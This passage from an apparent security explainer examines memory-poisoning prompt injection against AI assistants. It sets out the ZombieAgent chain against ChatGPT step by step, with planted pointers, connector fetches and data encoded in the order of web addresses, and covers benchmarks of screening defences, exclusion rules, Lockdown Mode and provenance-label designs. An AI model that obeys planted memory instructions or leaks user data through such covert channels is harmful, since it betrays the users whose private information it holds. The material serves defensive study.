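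LayerX withheld the technical details, so its post does not show which part of ChatGPT accepted the request. Rules that act inside a chat would probably not have helped, because the model opened no outside content. The session flag would have stayed off, and a filter on the save tool would have had nothing to inspect. Web developers usually prevent this kind of forgery by requiring each request to include a secret value that other sites cannot read.

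The attack also suggests that the memory store itself should apply the write rules, rejecting any write that does not come through a known process or lacks a record of the session it came from. New routes into memory would then meet the same checks as the old ones, and developers would not have to remember to add checks to each feature.

### How well screening works

Screening appeals to developers because it seems to barely inconvenience users. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how much poisoned text screening lets through.

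For *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,760 test cases, reviewed 2,575 by hand and kept 1,227. In each case, an attacker's text reaches an assistant's memory through the user's input, a tool result or another agent, and a later task tests whether the text changes what the assistant does. The team ran every case with and without the attacker's text on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and repeated each run five times. With no defence, the later answer matched the attacker's aim in 62.6% of cases on average, and in at least 54% for every model.

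In some cases, the attacker plants a single entry that is plainly harmful. In others, the attacker splits the harmful content across several entries that look innocent separately. In the rest, the attacker plants an entry, like the note about Ruth's bookkeeper, that stays inactive until a particular subject comes up. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the attacker succeeded.

| Defence | All cases | One harmful entry | Split across entries | Waits for a trigger |
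|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta | 27.7 | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| Consistency check on each new entry | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language model judging each new entry | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Several defences combined | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

None of these defences greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks, which stayed above 93%. They worked best on entries that were visibly harmful when stored. The consistency check caught nearly all of those but missed more than a quarter of the entries whose harm depended on a later trigger. To confirm that the planted entries had corrupted the answers, Gao and colleagues removed those entries from what the assistant retrieved and reran the tasks. In the trigger cases, 92.2% of the corrupted answers became clean. A filter that checks entries one at a time cannot detect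 harm that arises only when an entry is combined with another or used in a later conversation.

The figures in the table may also be optimistic, because the attacks came from a fixed set. A real attacker could keep rewriting an entry until it passed the filter. The team also found that text arriving through tool results or other agents did more damage than text in the user's input, which is a reason to restrict outside content before restricting user input.

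The second benchmark, by Dash and colleagues, tested detectors that look for malicious instructions in outside text before the agent stores anything. It has 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless cases, covering work such as email, Slack messages and web browsing. The team inspected the memory of both agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, after each attack. On average, OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 34.3% of attacks and Hermes in 66.7%.

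Of four existing detectors tested, PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, did best. It caught 67.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless cases. DataFilter and CommandSans flagged about half of the harmless cases, too many for use in a product. PIGuard raised almost no false alarms but caught only 38.3% of attacks. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks helped little or not at all, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 61.6%.

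PromptArmor misses about a third of attacks, and an attacker can send more emails for free. If its mistakes were independent, an attacker who sent three different emails would get at least one past it 69% of the time. An attacker can also exploit the pattern in its mistakes, since it caught 84.4% of the attacks that contained a recognisable command but only 42.5% of those written as plausible facts or as records of past work. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a false fact in a document looks the same as a true one.

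The way an agent decides what to save affected how often false facts entered memory much more than any detector did. A fabricated policy or preference entered memory in 8.3% of cases with OpenClaw and 64.5% with Hermes, which saves far more readily. The two agents differ in other ways, and the benchmark covered only one model. For email, Slack and web pages, it also gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as external data. Still, the gap is large enough that adding a short list of things worth remembering to the agent's instructions seems a simple first measure. A developer cannot rely on it alone, since it is another rule that the model applies to itself.

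Screening is most useful on the writes that the session rule allows. If Ruth pastes a client's message into a chat that has opened nothing else, the flag stays off and the software treats the message as hers. A language model that checks each memory entry might catch a note telling the assistant to send her tax figures to an unfamiliar address, and a confirmation box could show her the address before the software stores the note.

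## Barring memory and connectors from the same chat, and why order matters

Some planted entries will get past any restriction on writes, so developers also need to limit what a poisoned memory can do. One way is same-session exclusion, a rule that no chat may use both memory and connectors. If Ruth's Friday chat could have read her memory or sent email, but not both, the planted note about her bookkeeper would never have reached the email tool. ChatGPT had such a rule in 2025, but a researcher got around it by using the two features in the order it didn't cover.

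### ZombieAgent

Zvika Babo of Radware found the gap in September 2025, and Radware named the attack ZombieAgent. It followed ShadowLeak, another attack Radware had found, in which a single crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from the user's Gmail account. Attacks like ShadowLeak typically had ChatGPT add the stolen data to the end of a web address that the attacker controlled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them.

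OpenAI also had two rules to stop attackers from using memory to steal data chat after chat. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes them:

- The exclusion rule: once ChatGPT has used a connector in a chat, it cannot use memory in that chat.
- The address rule: ChatGPT cannot open a web address that an attacker has placed in memory.

Babo found that the exclusion rule stopped ChatGPT from using memory after a connector, but not from using a connector after memory. In the demonstration, text in a file the user shared made ChatGPT store two standing instructions in memory. One was to open a particular email from the attacker whenever the user wrote a message, and to do what the email said. The other was to save any sensitive information the user shared. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered each message, even in new chats.

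Every step of the attack complied with OpenAI's rules:

| Step | What happens | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text in a shared file makes ChatGPT change its memory | The chat has not used a connector |
| 2 | A later chat loads memory | This chat has not used a connector yet |
| 3 | A stored entry directs ChatGPT to an email in the user's inbox | The entry identifies an email and contains no web address |
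| 4 | The Gmail connector fetches the email | The exclusion rule bars memory after a connector, not a connector after memory |
| 5 | ChatGPT opens web addresses listed in the email, and the order in which it opens them spells out the user's data | The addresses came from the email, not from memory, and ChatGPT does not alter them |

The entry in step 3 is a pointer to the attacker's instructions, which are in the inbox, where the attacker can put anything by sending an email. This is how the attack satisfied the address rule. A filter that inspected the entry before storage would have found no address and no request to send data. A pointer can also be short enough to fit under a length cap.

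Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI and others. Three days later, Radware sent an improved version of the attack that, by its account, worked every time. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September and forwarded it to OpenAI, then contacted OpenAI again on 28 October after Radware asked for an update. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

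Radware's timeline gives the date of the ZombieAgent fix but doesn't describe it. OpenAI may have closed the gap in the exclusion rule, tightened its control of web addresses, stopped shared files from changing memory, or done some combination of these. The fix alone therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT began to enforce the exclusion in both directions.

ZombieAgent was a demonstration, and Radware's report names no victims, though other accounts imply that there were some. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), states that data theft had already occurred. A Radware press release (2026) quotes Pascal Geenens, a vice president at the company, on a "blind spot that attackers are already exploiting", but the legal note at the end classifies that remark as a forward-looking statement.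 Security Boulevard's *Radware Discloses ZombieAgent Technique to Compromise AI Agents* (2026) reported that Radware had yet to see this type of attack in the wild. That is only modest reassurance, because the whole attack runs on OpenAI's servers and a victim's own firewalls and logs would have recorded nothing.

### Why a rule that waits for a connector acts too late

The exclusion rule stopped text in a hostile email, read through a connector, from going straight into ChatGPT's memory. It left open the flow from memory to connectors, which an attacker needs to steer a later chat and get data out. Babo had to write to memory only once, and could do that through a shared file because the rule did not treat file sharing as connector use.

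The rule also depended on ChatGPT "using" memory at some identifiable moment. That makes sense for writing, which happens when the model calls a tool, but not for reading, because ChatGPT loads memory automatically. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how instructions in a web page or PDF could get ChatGPT to send details of the user's past chats to an outside server without needing to trigger a memory search.

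If the software switches off the memory tool when the model first calls a connector, the model can no longer save or look up memories. But the memories the software loaded earlier are still in the context, and the model reads them again for every reply.

The software could go further and delete the loaded text at that moment. This would protect some of what the assistant knows about the user, but not facts it had already repeated in its replies. Nor would it stop ZombieAgent, because by then the stored entry has already led the model to write a connector request, and that single request fetches the email containing the rest of the attacker's instructions.

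An exclusion rule has to count loading memory as using it, and the software has to check the rule before it runs the connector. OpenAI describes blocks on new memory writes for some app calls, but these take effect later than that check.

### Banning both orders

Developers could close Babo's gap by making the rule work in both directions. After a chat has used a connector, the software would block it from reading or writing memory, and after a chat has used memory, the software would block connectors. In the ZombieAgent chain, the later chat loads memory and the model requests the attacker's email, but the software would reject that request at step 4, so the web addresses would never reach the chat. On Ruth's Friday, the software would block the email for the same reason.

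If the assistant loads memory into every chat, though, this rule would disable connectors for anyone who has memory switched on. A two-way ban makes sense only if the assistant leaves memory out of the context until the model retrieves it, as Claude did with its search tools when Willison tested it. Once the chat uses one feature, the software can switch off the other. Many models can call several tools at once, so the software also has to handle simultaneous requests. If it checks each request separately, before either has run, it may allow both.

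The main drawback for users is unpredictability. Ruth might ask for advice on her fees, which leads the model to look up her past rates, and find five messages later that the assistant cannot open a client's brief. A lookup that she did not ask for and may not have noticed would have blocked the connector. People on OpenAI's forum had a similar experience with Developer Mode. A product with a two-way ban should at least tell the user which feature it has switched off and offer to continue in a new chat.

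The ban also doesn't stop attacks that do not involve a connector. Step 1 of the chain still works, because the user shares the file directly. The planted entry stays in memory and can affect every later chat that reads it. Radware showed that this could do harm without any data leaving the account, by changing a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice.

Web pages cause a similar problem. Tenable's researchers planted memories through a web page and, SecurityWeek reported, also used one to extract memories and chat history through links that passed ChatGPT's safety check. The attack needed only memory and web browsing in the chat, and a two-way ban between memory and connectors would have left both on.

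The developer could extend the ban to every source and sink listed earlier, including uploaded files, web search and links. A chat with memory could then do little except talk to the user. That may suit a personal coach or tutor, but an office assistant would lose most of its purpose.

### Choosing memory or connectors when the chat opens

A simpler version has the user or the product choose either memory or connectors at the start of a chat, and the choice holds until the chat ends. In a memory chat, the software gives the model no connector tools. In a connector chat, it never loads memory and ignores requests to save new memories.

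OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites, run code and use connectors to read services such as Google Drive. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with it, explains that OpenAI switched memory off for all users at launch to reduce the risk of prompt injections extracting data from memory, and might revisit the decision.

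ChatGPT's temporary chats show that letting the user choose is also practical. The user picks a personalized or unpersonalized chat before the first message and, according to OpenAI, cannot change it once the conversation has started. But the choice covers memory and apps together, so the user gets both or neither. To separate them, OpenAI would need to offer a switch for each and prevent users from turning both on in the same chat.

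The ZombieAgent chain fails under either choice. If the later chat has memory, the model finds the pointer but has no connector to fetch the email. If the chat has connectors, the pointer never enters the context. An attacker can't exploit the order of events, because nothing the model does during the chat changes which features it has. A choice made when the chat opens is therefore easier to enforce than a two-way ban, and easier for a user to understand.

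This rule is inconvenient because people often don't know at the start what a chat will need. Someone who picks memory and then needs to check their email must open another chat and explain the task again, though they could copy the missing detail across by hand. Copying a remembered fact into a connector chat is fairly safe, since the user sees the fact and moves nothing else. Copying text from an email into a memory chat is riskier, because the software will record a stranger's words as the user's own.

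The choice between memory and connectors must also apply to the background process that updates the memory summary. Otherwise, text from a stranger's email could still enter memory after a connector chat closes.

Choosing between memory and connectors when a chat opens does not prevent leaks within a single connector chat. Radware's report describes two such attacks alongside the one that used memory. In one, the user asks ChatGPT to do any task involving Gmail, ChatGPT reads a hostile email while going through the inbox, and the email's instructions make it send out private data. In the other, the instructions are in a file the user shares. Neither attack needs memory, because the inbox supplies the private data.

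OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent suggest how much of the risk remained with memory off. The company tested whether the model would ignore instructions to leak data when it used a browser that works from images of web pages. The model ignored 78% of attempts to extract information already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the information first. These figures cover the model without the filters, confirmations and other protections that OpenAI added, so they do not measure how often an attack on the product would have succeeded. They do show why switching off memory could not be the only defence. For someone with years of email in a connected account, the inbox probably holds more worth stealing than memory does.

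### Allowing both but blocking what leaves

The remaining fix lets a chat use memory and connectors together but stops it from sending anything out. The assistant can read the user's email and draw on what it remembers, but the software blocks it from sending messages, changing shared files or opening web addresses that an outsider could monitor.

In the ZombieAgent chain, steps 1 to 4 go ahead and step 5 fails. ChatGPT loads the poisoned memory, fetches the attacker's email and may try to obey it, but it cannot open the addresses. The same block stops a single hostile email from leaking the inbox and a web page from extracting memories, because all these attacks need to send data out. It protects against more attacks than either form of exclusion does.

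Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, is the nearest existing example. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it leaves memory and file uploads unchanged and limits outgoing network requests. Web browsing uses only stored pages, so results may be outdated or missing. Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable, and ChatGPT may not display images in its ordinary replies. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live access to outside services and app write actions that conflict with its protections.

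Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable apps in company workspaces. Administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises against allowing any write action whose effects an attacker could see. If an administrator enables Lockdown Mode but leaves a broad sharing action available, an attacker could still use that action to exfiltrate data.

The block has to be in place before the chat loads any text a stranger could have influenced. That may include memory, so the block has to start with the chat. A block that began only when a connector returned a suspicious email would repeat the mistake in the exclusion rule, because a planted memory entry could already have made the assistant send data out. ChatGPT users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which is convenient but removes the protection from whatever that chat has already read.

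A block on sending data works only if it covers every route by which data can leave. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's web page previews that let data out despite Lockdown Mode, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI warns that some risk may remain from enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. The block also leaves poisoned entries in memory, so the danger returns if the user turns the block off.

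Exclusion and a send block prevent different kinds of everyday tasks. Das and colleagues defined seven tasks that people might give an email assistant with memory, two of which test recall over shorter and longer periods. The table shows how the repairs affect these tasks. A two-way ban and an opening choice have the same effect, so they share a column.

| Task | Memory and connectors kept apart | Both allowed, sending blocked |
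|---|---|---|
| Recall facts the user gave in earlier chats | Works | Works |
| Recall the assistant's own earlier suggestions | Works | Works |
| Read the inbox, and later recall what was in it | Fails | Works |
| Answer an email with content the user supplies | Works | Fails |
| Answer an email using facts saved while reading the inbox | Fails | Fails |
| Answer an email using the inbox and facts from earlier chats | Fails | Fails |

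Someone who mainly wants an assistant to answer routine email would lose less under exclusion. The send block would be better for someone who wants help keeping track of a busy inbox and is happy to send the replies personally. Neither repair preserves the tasks in the last two rows, which are probably why people connect their email to an assistant that remembers them.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

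These repairs treat memory and connectors as the things to separate, although the attacks keep finding other features to use. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has proposed a rule that works with properties instead. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on Willison's lethal trifecta and on a similarly named security policy for the Chromium browser. It recommends that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an AI agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

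- it can process untrusted input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something outside the conversation or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Alternatively, the agent can start a new session, which Meta defines as one with a fresh context window.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions that do damage without revealing anything, such as deleting a file. Meta gives the example of an email assistant attacked through a spam message. The developer can remove one of the properties by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, running it somewhere with no real private data, or requiring that its messages go to trusted recipients or get a person's approval first.

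The rule also covers the leaks that same-session exclusion misses. A chat that reads Gmail and can open any web address has all three properties even with memory off, so the single-email attack would trigger a request for approval. Meta warns that users may approve a request without reading it, and that an agent that follows the rule can still give wrong answers because of an injected instruction.

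The difficulty with memory lies in the phrase "within a session". Meta's reasoning depends on a new session starting clean. Persistent memory can supply two of the three properties by itself, as it can with the trifecta, so a chat may have a property that the developer believes is absent:

| Property the developer removes | How this protects a session without memory | What memory can bring back |
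|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads only trusted sources | Text that a stranger planted in an earlier chat |
| Private data | The assistant has no access to sensitive files or accounts | Private details saved in an earlier chat |
| Outside action | The assistant cannot send anything without approval | Nothing, because a stored entry cannot add a tool |

Ruth's Friday chat fits the top row. If her assistant could send email but not read her inbox, and she had opened no files or web pages, a developer counting that chat's properties would find only private data and outside action, and would let the assistant work without approval. The developer would miss the third property, untrusted content, which was in the note saved on Monday.

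The middle row matches ZombieAgent's other stored instruction, which was to save sensitive information whenever the user shared it. Those details could appear in a later chat with no connection to the user's accounts. A developer might treat that chat as safe for browsing the open web because it seems to contain nothing to steal.

When the assistant has memory, only the combination without outside action still prevents exfiltration. A planted memory entry can put instructions and data into a chat, but it cannot give the model a tool that the software has withheld. The send block relies on this, and it assumes that the developer has found every way data can leave the chat.

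Memory also conflicts with an exception Meta makes for longer tasks, under which an agent may move from one pair of properties to another within a session if the change goes one way. For example, it could browse the web with no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. The order matters because a page the agent read earlier could otherwise make it send the files out. An assistant that loads memory at the start has private data from its first message, so it can never be in the first stage of this sequence.

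Developers can partly repair the rule by deciding how to count memory, including whether saving an entry counts as a change outside the conversation. Meta's examples of outside action include sending messages, making reservations and changing a company's systems, but none involves persistent memory. If a developer counts saving an entry, Ruth's Monday chat had all three properties, because it read a stranger's file, had her personal details loaded and was about to change the assistant's memory. The assistant would have had to ask her before storing the note. She would also have to approve every genuine detail it tried to save from a client's file.

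The stricter approach is to count memory as both untrusted input and private data whenever a chat loads it. Every chat with memory then has two properties from the start and may not act outside the conversation without approval. This is safe, but it treats an entry Ruth typed herself the same as one a stranger planted, unless the software records who wrote each entry. Meta suggests a similar check for an internal coding agent, which would filter everything the agent reads by author. For memory, the check works only if the record of authorship is kept from the chat where the assistant saved the entry to the chat where it uses it.

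## Carrying trust labels from one chat to the next

Meta's check on authorship works only if the assistant records who wrote each memory entry and still has that record when a later chat uses the entry. Information-flow control, an old computer security technique, keeps such records, and in 2026 several research teams adapted it to assistants with memory. It would let Ruth's assistant send email in chats that draw only on what she told it, and refuse in chats that draw on the client's file. The main difficulty is that a language model rewrites most of what it stores, and the record of origin can get lost in the rewriting.

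### Information-flow control

Software that uses information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on when the data moves, and checks it before the data reaches a place where it could do harm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) defines such a system by four parts: a set of labels, an ordering that determines which flows are allowed, a function that gives each item its label, and a check that compares the labels of source and destination before anything moves. The check uses only the labels, not the text, so clever wording doesn't affect the result.

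A label can describe integrity, which is how far the software should trust the data, or confidentiality, which is who may see it. A stranger's email has low integrity even if it contains no secrets, and Ruth's tax figures are confidential even though the software can trust them because she typed them herself. Integrity labels go back to a model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's low-water-mark policy, under which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself.

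Two recent systems, FIDES and CaMeL, apply these ideas to AI agents while they carry out a task. According to Girrens and Wang (2026, *SPA*), FIDES keeps an integrity label and a confidentiality label for everything the model has read so far, and checks each tool call against both. CaMeL uses two models. One sees only the user's request and turns it into a program, and the other reads outside text but cannot change the program. Every value in the program carries a capability, which records where the value came from and who may receive it. The software compares this record with a policy for the tool. Capabilities can express finer rules than plain labels, but the protection depends on how well people write the policies.

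Neither FIDES nor CaMeL covers persistent memory. Ouyang and Hou (2026) note in *Memlineage* that FIDES erases its labels when a run ends, and Hu and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks tool arguments only within a single run. FIDES could have blocked a suspicious email on Monday, but a note saved that day would have come back on Friday without a label.

### Four rules for a label that lasts

Das and colleagues extend the low-water-mark idea to memory with only two labels, tainted and untainted. Every session starts untainted, and the software then applies four rules:

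1. Tainting: a session becomes tainted when the assistant uses a source or retrieves a tainted memory entry.
2. No reset: a tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Write labelling: each new memory entry takes the session's label at that moment and keeps it permanently.
4. Sink blocking: while a session is tainted, the software refuses every call to a sink.

Unlike the session rule for writes, this policy lets the assistant save what it learned from a stranger's file. An honest client's deadline stays in memory, and Ruth can ask about it later, but the assistant can't send anything in the chat that retrieves it.

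In Ruth's case, where the assistant opens the file through her storage connector, the labels change as follows.

| Event | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's chat opens | None | Session untainted |
| The assistant reads the client's file | Tainting | Session tainted |
| The assistant saves the note about the bookkeeper | Write labelling | Note tainted |
| Friday's chat opens | None | Session untainted |
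| The software copies the note into the context | Tainting | Session tainted |
| The model calls the email tool | Sink blocking | Software refuses the call |

Ruth still gets an answer about her expenses, and the note may still distort it, because the policy restricts only what leaves.

This attack must fail. The assistant wrote the note on Monday after reading the file, so by the tainting and no-reset rules Monday's session was already tainted, and write labelling made the note tainted too. The note can prompt an email on Friday only if it is in Friday's context, and retrieving it taints Friday's session. Sink blocking then prevents the email from going out.

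This argument doesn't depend on how the model reacts to the note, so it holds even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. A single-chat attack fails too, because reading the inbox taints the session before the model can call a sink. Das and colleagues found no successful attack under the policy in their tests, although the policy blocked a lot of useful work.

The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. The software must recognise every source and sink, apply the rules to every process that writes memory, and keep the labels where neither the model nor an attacker can alter them. The user's own messages must also be safe. Das and colleagues could meet these conditions fairly easily because their simulated assistant had two tools that read the inbox and three that sent, answered or forwarded mail. ChatGPT has many more ways for data to enter and leave.

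### Which tools go on the lists

File uploads are easy to leave off the list of sources. If Ruth uploads the client's file herself, the software may add the file's text to the context along with her message, without any tool call that could set the label. Designers also tend to leave web fetches off the list of sinks, because fetching a page looks like reading.

Both decisions change the outcome. The table applies the four rules to two attacks that begin with an uploaded file. In a version of Ruth's case, the data leaves by email. In ZombieAgent, a stored pointer makes the assistant fetch the attacker's email, and the data leaves through web addresses. In every case, the inbox counts as a source and sending email counts as a sink.

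| Upload is a source | Web fetch is a sink | Ruth's case | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |
| Yes | No | Blocked | Data leaves |
| No | Yes | Data leaves | Blocked |
| No | No | Data leaves | Data leaves |

In the third row, the policy stops ZombieAgent only because the attack reads a hostile email before it opens any address. If the stored entry had contained everything the attacker needed, the session would have stayed untainted and the policy would have let the data out. A developer who tested only against ZombieAgent might wrongly conclude that uploads don't matter.

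Web fetching also violates the proof's assumption that no tool is both a source and a sink. A fetched page brings in a stranger's text, and its address sends data out. If a developer lists the tool as both, a chat can open at most one page, because that page taints the session and the software refuses the next fetch. The developer could avoid this by splitting the tool in two. A tool that opens stored copies of pages, as Lockdown Mode does, would be only a source, while a live fetch would remain both.

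Developers also have to decide which connector searches to list as sinks. They could reasonably leave out Gmail searches, but they should include searches through a custom app run by an unknown company.

### How rewriting removes a label

Das and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover laundering, their term for tainted text that reaches memory as an untainted entry. Under the four rules, the model cannot launder a file by rephrasing it within the chat, because the session's label applies to whatever the assistant saves there. The danger comes from writes made outside the chat, such as updates to ChatGPT's memory summary. If the background process read Monday's transcript without its label, it would treat the session as having used no source and write an untainted summary.

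The remedy is to treat reading a tainted transcript like retrieving a tainted entry. But then one email from a stranger would taint the entire summary, unless the software kept separate summaries for tainted and untainted chats.

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had several models condense outside text into short memories, to measure how thoroughly the rewriting hid the text's origin. The prompt asked for helpful notes and did not mention trust. On cases adapted from AgentDojo, a common benchmark of simulated tasks and prompt injections, 95.8 to 100% of the memories presented the outside text as the user's own history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. For example, a web page's suggestion to resume a certain workflow could become a note that the user resumes it.

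Filtering the stored text did little to help. When the model Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, attacks succeeded in 93.3% of one set of cases, both without a defence and with a prompt-injection filter. The model's rewriting had already removed the wording that such a filter looks for.

Xu and colleagues keep the origin of each memory in records that only the software can write. Each claim in a memory gets no more authority than the least trusted source behind it, even if the memory contains the words "user-confirmed". With this rule, no unauthorised high-risk action got through in their tests. The tests assumed that the records of origin and the risk level of each action were correct, so the result mostly confirms the rule's logic.

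Rewriting can also remove a confidentiality label. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) describes a note about a bug in a project covered by a non-disclosure agreement. After two paraphrases, the note has become a remark about better login security, and software that recognises the project by name no longer detects it. That remark reveals little secret information, but a paraphrase that dropped only the project's name would also go undetected and would reveal much more.

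Long chats can lose labels even if the assistant has no memory feature. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) traces an attack on released coding agents through such a summary to a harmful action the agents carried out. A label on the whole session survives compaction because it is attached to the chat, but labels on individual passages survive only if the software can tell which parts of the summary came from which passage.

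### Data hidden in tool arguments

Sink blocking covers only the tools on the list, and a tool that seems harmless can leak data through the requests the model sends it. Das and colleagues leave this problem open too.

Suppose Ruth's assistant can book appointments in a calendar she shares with clients. An appointment's title could contain her income, so a careful developer might forbid free text there. But the appointment's time could still encode a digit, and no check on the request's format would reveal that the model had chosen 10:15 over 10:30 for that reason. ZombieAgent similarly encoded data in the order of web addresses.

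The only complete defense is to treat every tool whose effects an outsider can observe as a sink, which blocks much more than email. Limiting each tool to a few fixed choices is more practical and slows the leak, but an attacker who has poisoned the memory can repeat the attack in every later chat.

### Text that the user pastes

All these designs trust the user, so when Ruth pastes a client's message into the chat, neither the session nor any note the assistant saves from the message is marked as tainted. Girrens and Wang exclude attacks through the user's prompt from their scope, and Ouyang and Hou treat user prompts as trusted. In Hu and colleagues' design, messages from the user get the highest authority available, so the fraudster's words would outrank almost everything else in memory.

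Labelling all pasted text as untrusted would also cover the user's own notes and drafts, so under the four rules, pasting any of them would disable sending for the rest of the chat. Asking the user whether they wrote the text might work better, if the question appears only for long passages.

### Private data that builds up in memory

The four rules track trust but not confidentiality, so an untainted session may send anything in memory to anyone. Private information can leak with no attacker involved and every rule satisfied. For example, Ruth could ask the assistant to tell a client that a translation will be late, and it could explain that she has a hospital appointment, which it remembers from a chat in March.

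*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives a business example of this problem. An agent using Mem0 stores a confidential revenue forecast from a document in one session. Three days later, it retrieves the forecast while drafting a report and copies it in. NeuroTaint, the tracking system the paper introduces, saves its records of where data came from at the end of the first session and reloads them in the later one, so it can trace the report back to the forecast. Ouyang and Hou object that NeuroTaint does not sign these records, so anyone able to write to the memory store could relabel an entry.

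To prevent leaks, each memory entry needs a label stating who may receive it, in addition to its trust label, and the assistant needs to check the recipient against that label before sending anything. This becomes harder as memory grows. An assistant that loads its whole memory into every chat will eventually load something that only the user should see, and a strict check on the session would then stop it from sending messages to anyone else. Entries that are harmless separately, such as a home town, an employer and a weekly clinic visit, may also identify someone when combined, and labels on single entries do not capture this risk.

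### Labels that spread too far

Taint spreads from chats to memory entries and back. If Ruth mentions her new phone number after the assistant has opened a client's file, the software stores the number as tainted, and any later chat that retrieves it cannot send email. If the assistant loads its full memory list into every chat, a single tainted entry disables the sinks in all of them until someone deletes that entry. If the software searches memory on each turn instead, a chat can become tainted halfway through because the user changed the subject and the search returned a tainted entry.

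Security researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated agent systems that varied in size, in how their parts connect and in which kinds of agent they contain. Some arrangements reduced the loss of useful work, but none could fully prevent it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that developers also need declassification, a controlled way of removing labels.

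Removing labels safely is hard because a model mixes everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that, for now, software can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. With an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed significantly more unneeded labels than six of seven alternatives, and no attack call got past an integrity policy. It kept almost all the labels that mattered for attacks, but an attacker could search for the exceptions, whereas the proof by Das and colleagues allows none.

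Girrens and Wang limit the spread by keeping stored text away from the model that decides what to do. In their design, SPA, a model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The model sees only a description of each stored result, for example that yesterday's invoice is available. The software checks that the plan passes no untrusted data to an action that requires trusted data, then fetches the stored contents and their labels as it carries out the plan.

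SPA was tested on a version of AgentDojo extended to tasks that span several requests. With the labels enforced, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases. The share of tasks completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an action to use outside data. For example, to pay an invoice, the assistant has to take the account number from the invoice.

### Labels on single entries

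Other designs label each memory entry separately, so that one hostile file does not taint everything saved in the same chat. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) decides each entry's label from the passages that support it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou) tracks how old entries influence new ones. *ClawMMU* (Hu and colleagues) gives a derived entry the lowest trust level among its inputs.

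| Design | What determines an entry's label | Confidentiality labels | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues' four rules | Everything the session had read | No | Tests on a simulated email assistant |
| AgentKernel | The passages that support the entry | Yes | None |
| MemLineage | The stored entries that influenced it | No | Scripted tests and small trials with live models |
| ClawMMU | Its least trusted input | No | None, as nobody has built it yet |

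AgentKernel divides a conversation into passages of known origin and extracts candidate memories. It then identifies the passages that support each candidate and looks for the least restrictive label under which the memory is still supported. Zou and colleagues give the example of a chat containing a user's preference, a private email and a web excerpt. A single label for the whole session would make every memory from that chat untrusted and secret, whereas AgentKernel keeps the preference trusted and public.

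This precision can lead to a mistake that session labels avoid. If an attacker writes text that blurs the boundary between passages, the software may attribute a false entry to the user and label it too leniently. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on a separate layer that limits which files and network addresses a tool can reach. That layer probably wouldn't help Ruth, because the email tool is supposed to reach her mail server. Zou and colleagues report no measurements of speed or security.

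### Labels that follow derived entries

MemLineage targets text that has been summarised several times. The assistant reads a hostile page and saves a summary, then weeks later uses that summary to write another, and so on. The assistant writes each new entry itself, so a signature proving who wrote it doesn't reveal the hostile source.

The software stores, with each memory entry, a link to every earlier entry that was in the context when the model wrote it. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the earlier entry influenced the new one. The new entry takes the least trusted label among the entries whose weight exceeds a chosen threshold, and the software refuses sensitive actions that depend on an untrusted earlier entry. Signatures protect the labels against tampering. These steps add less than a millisecond to a typical read or write.

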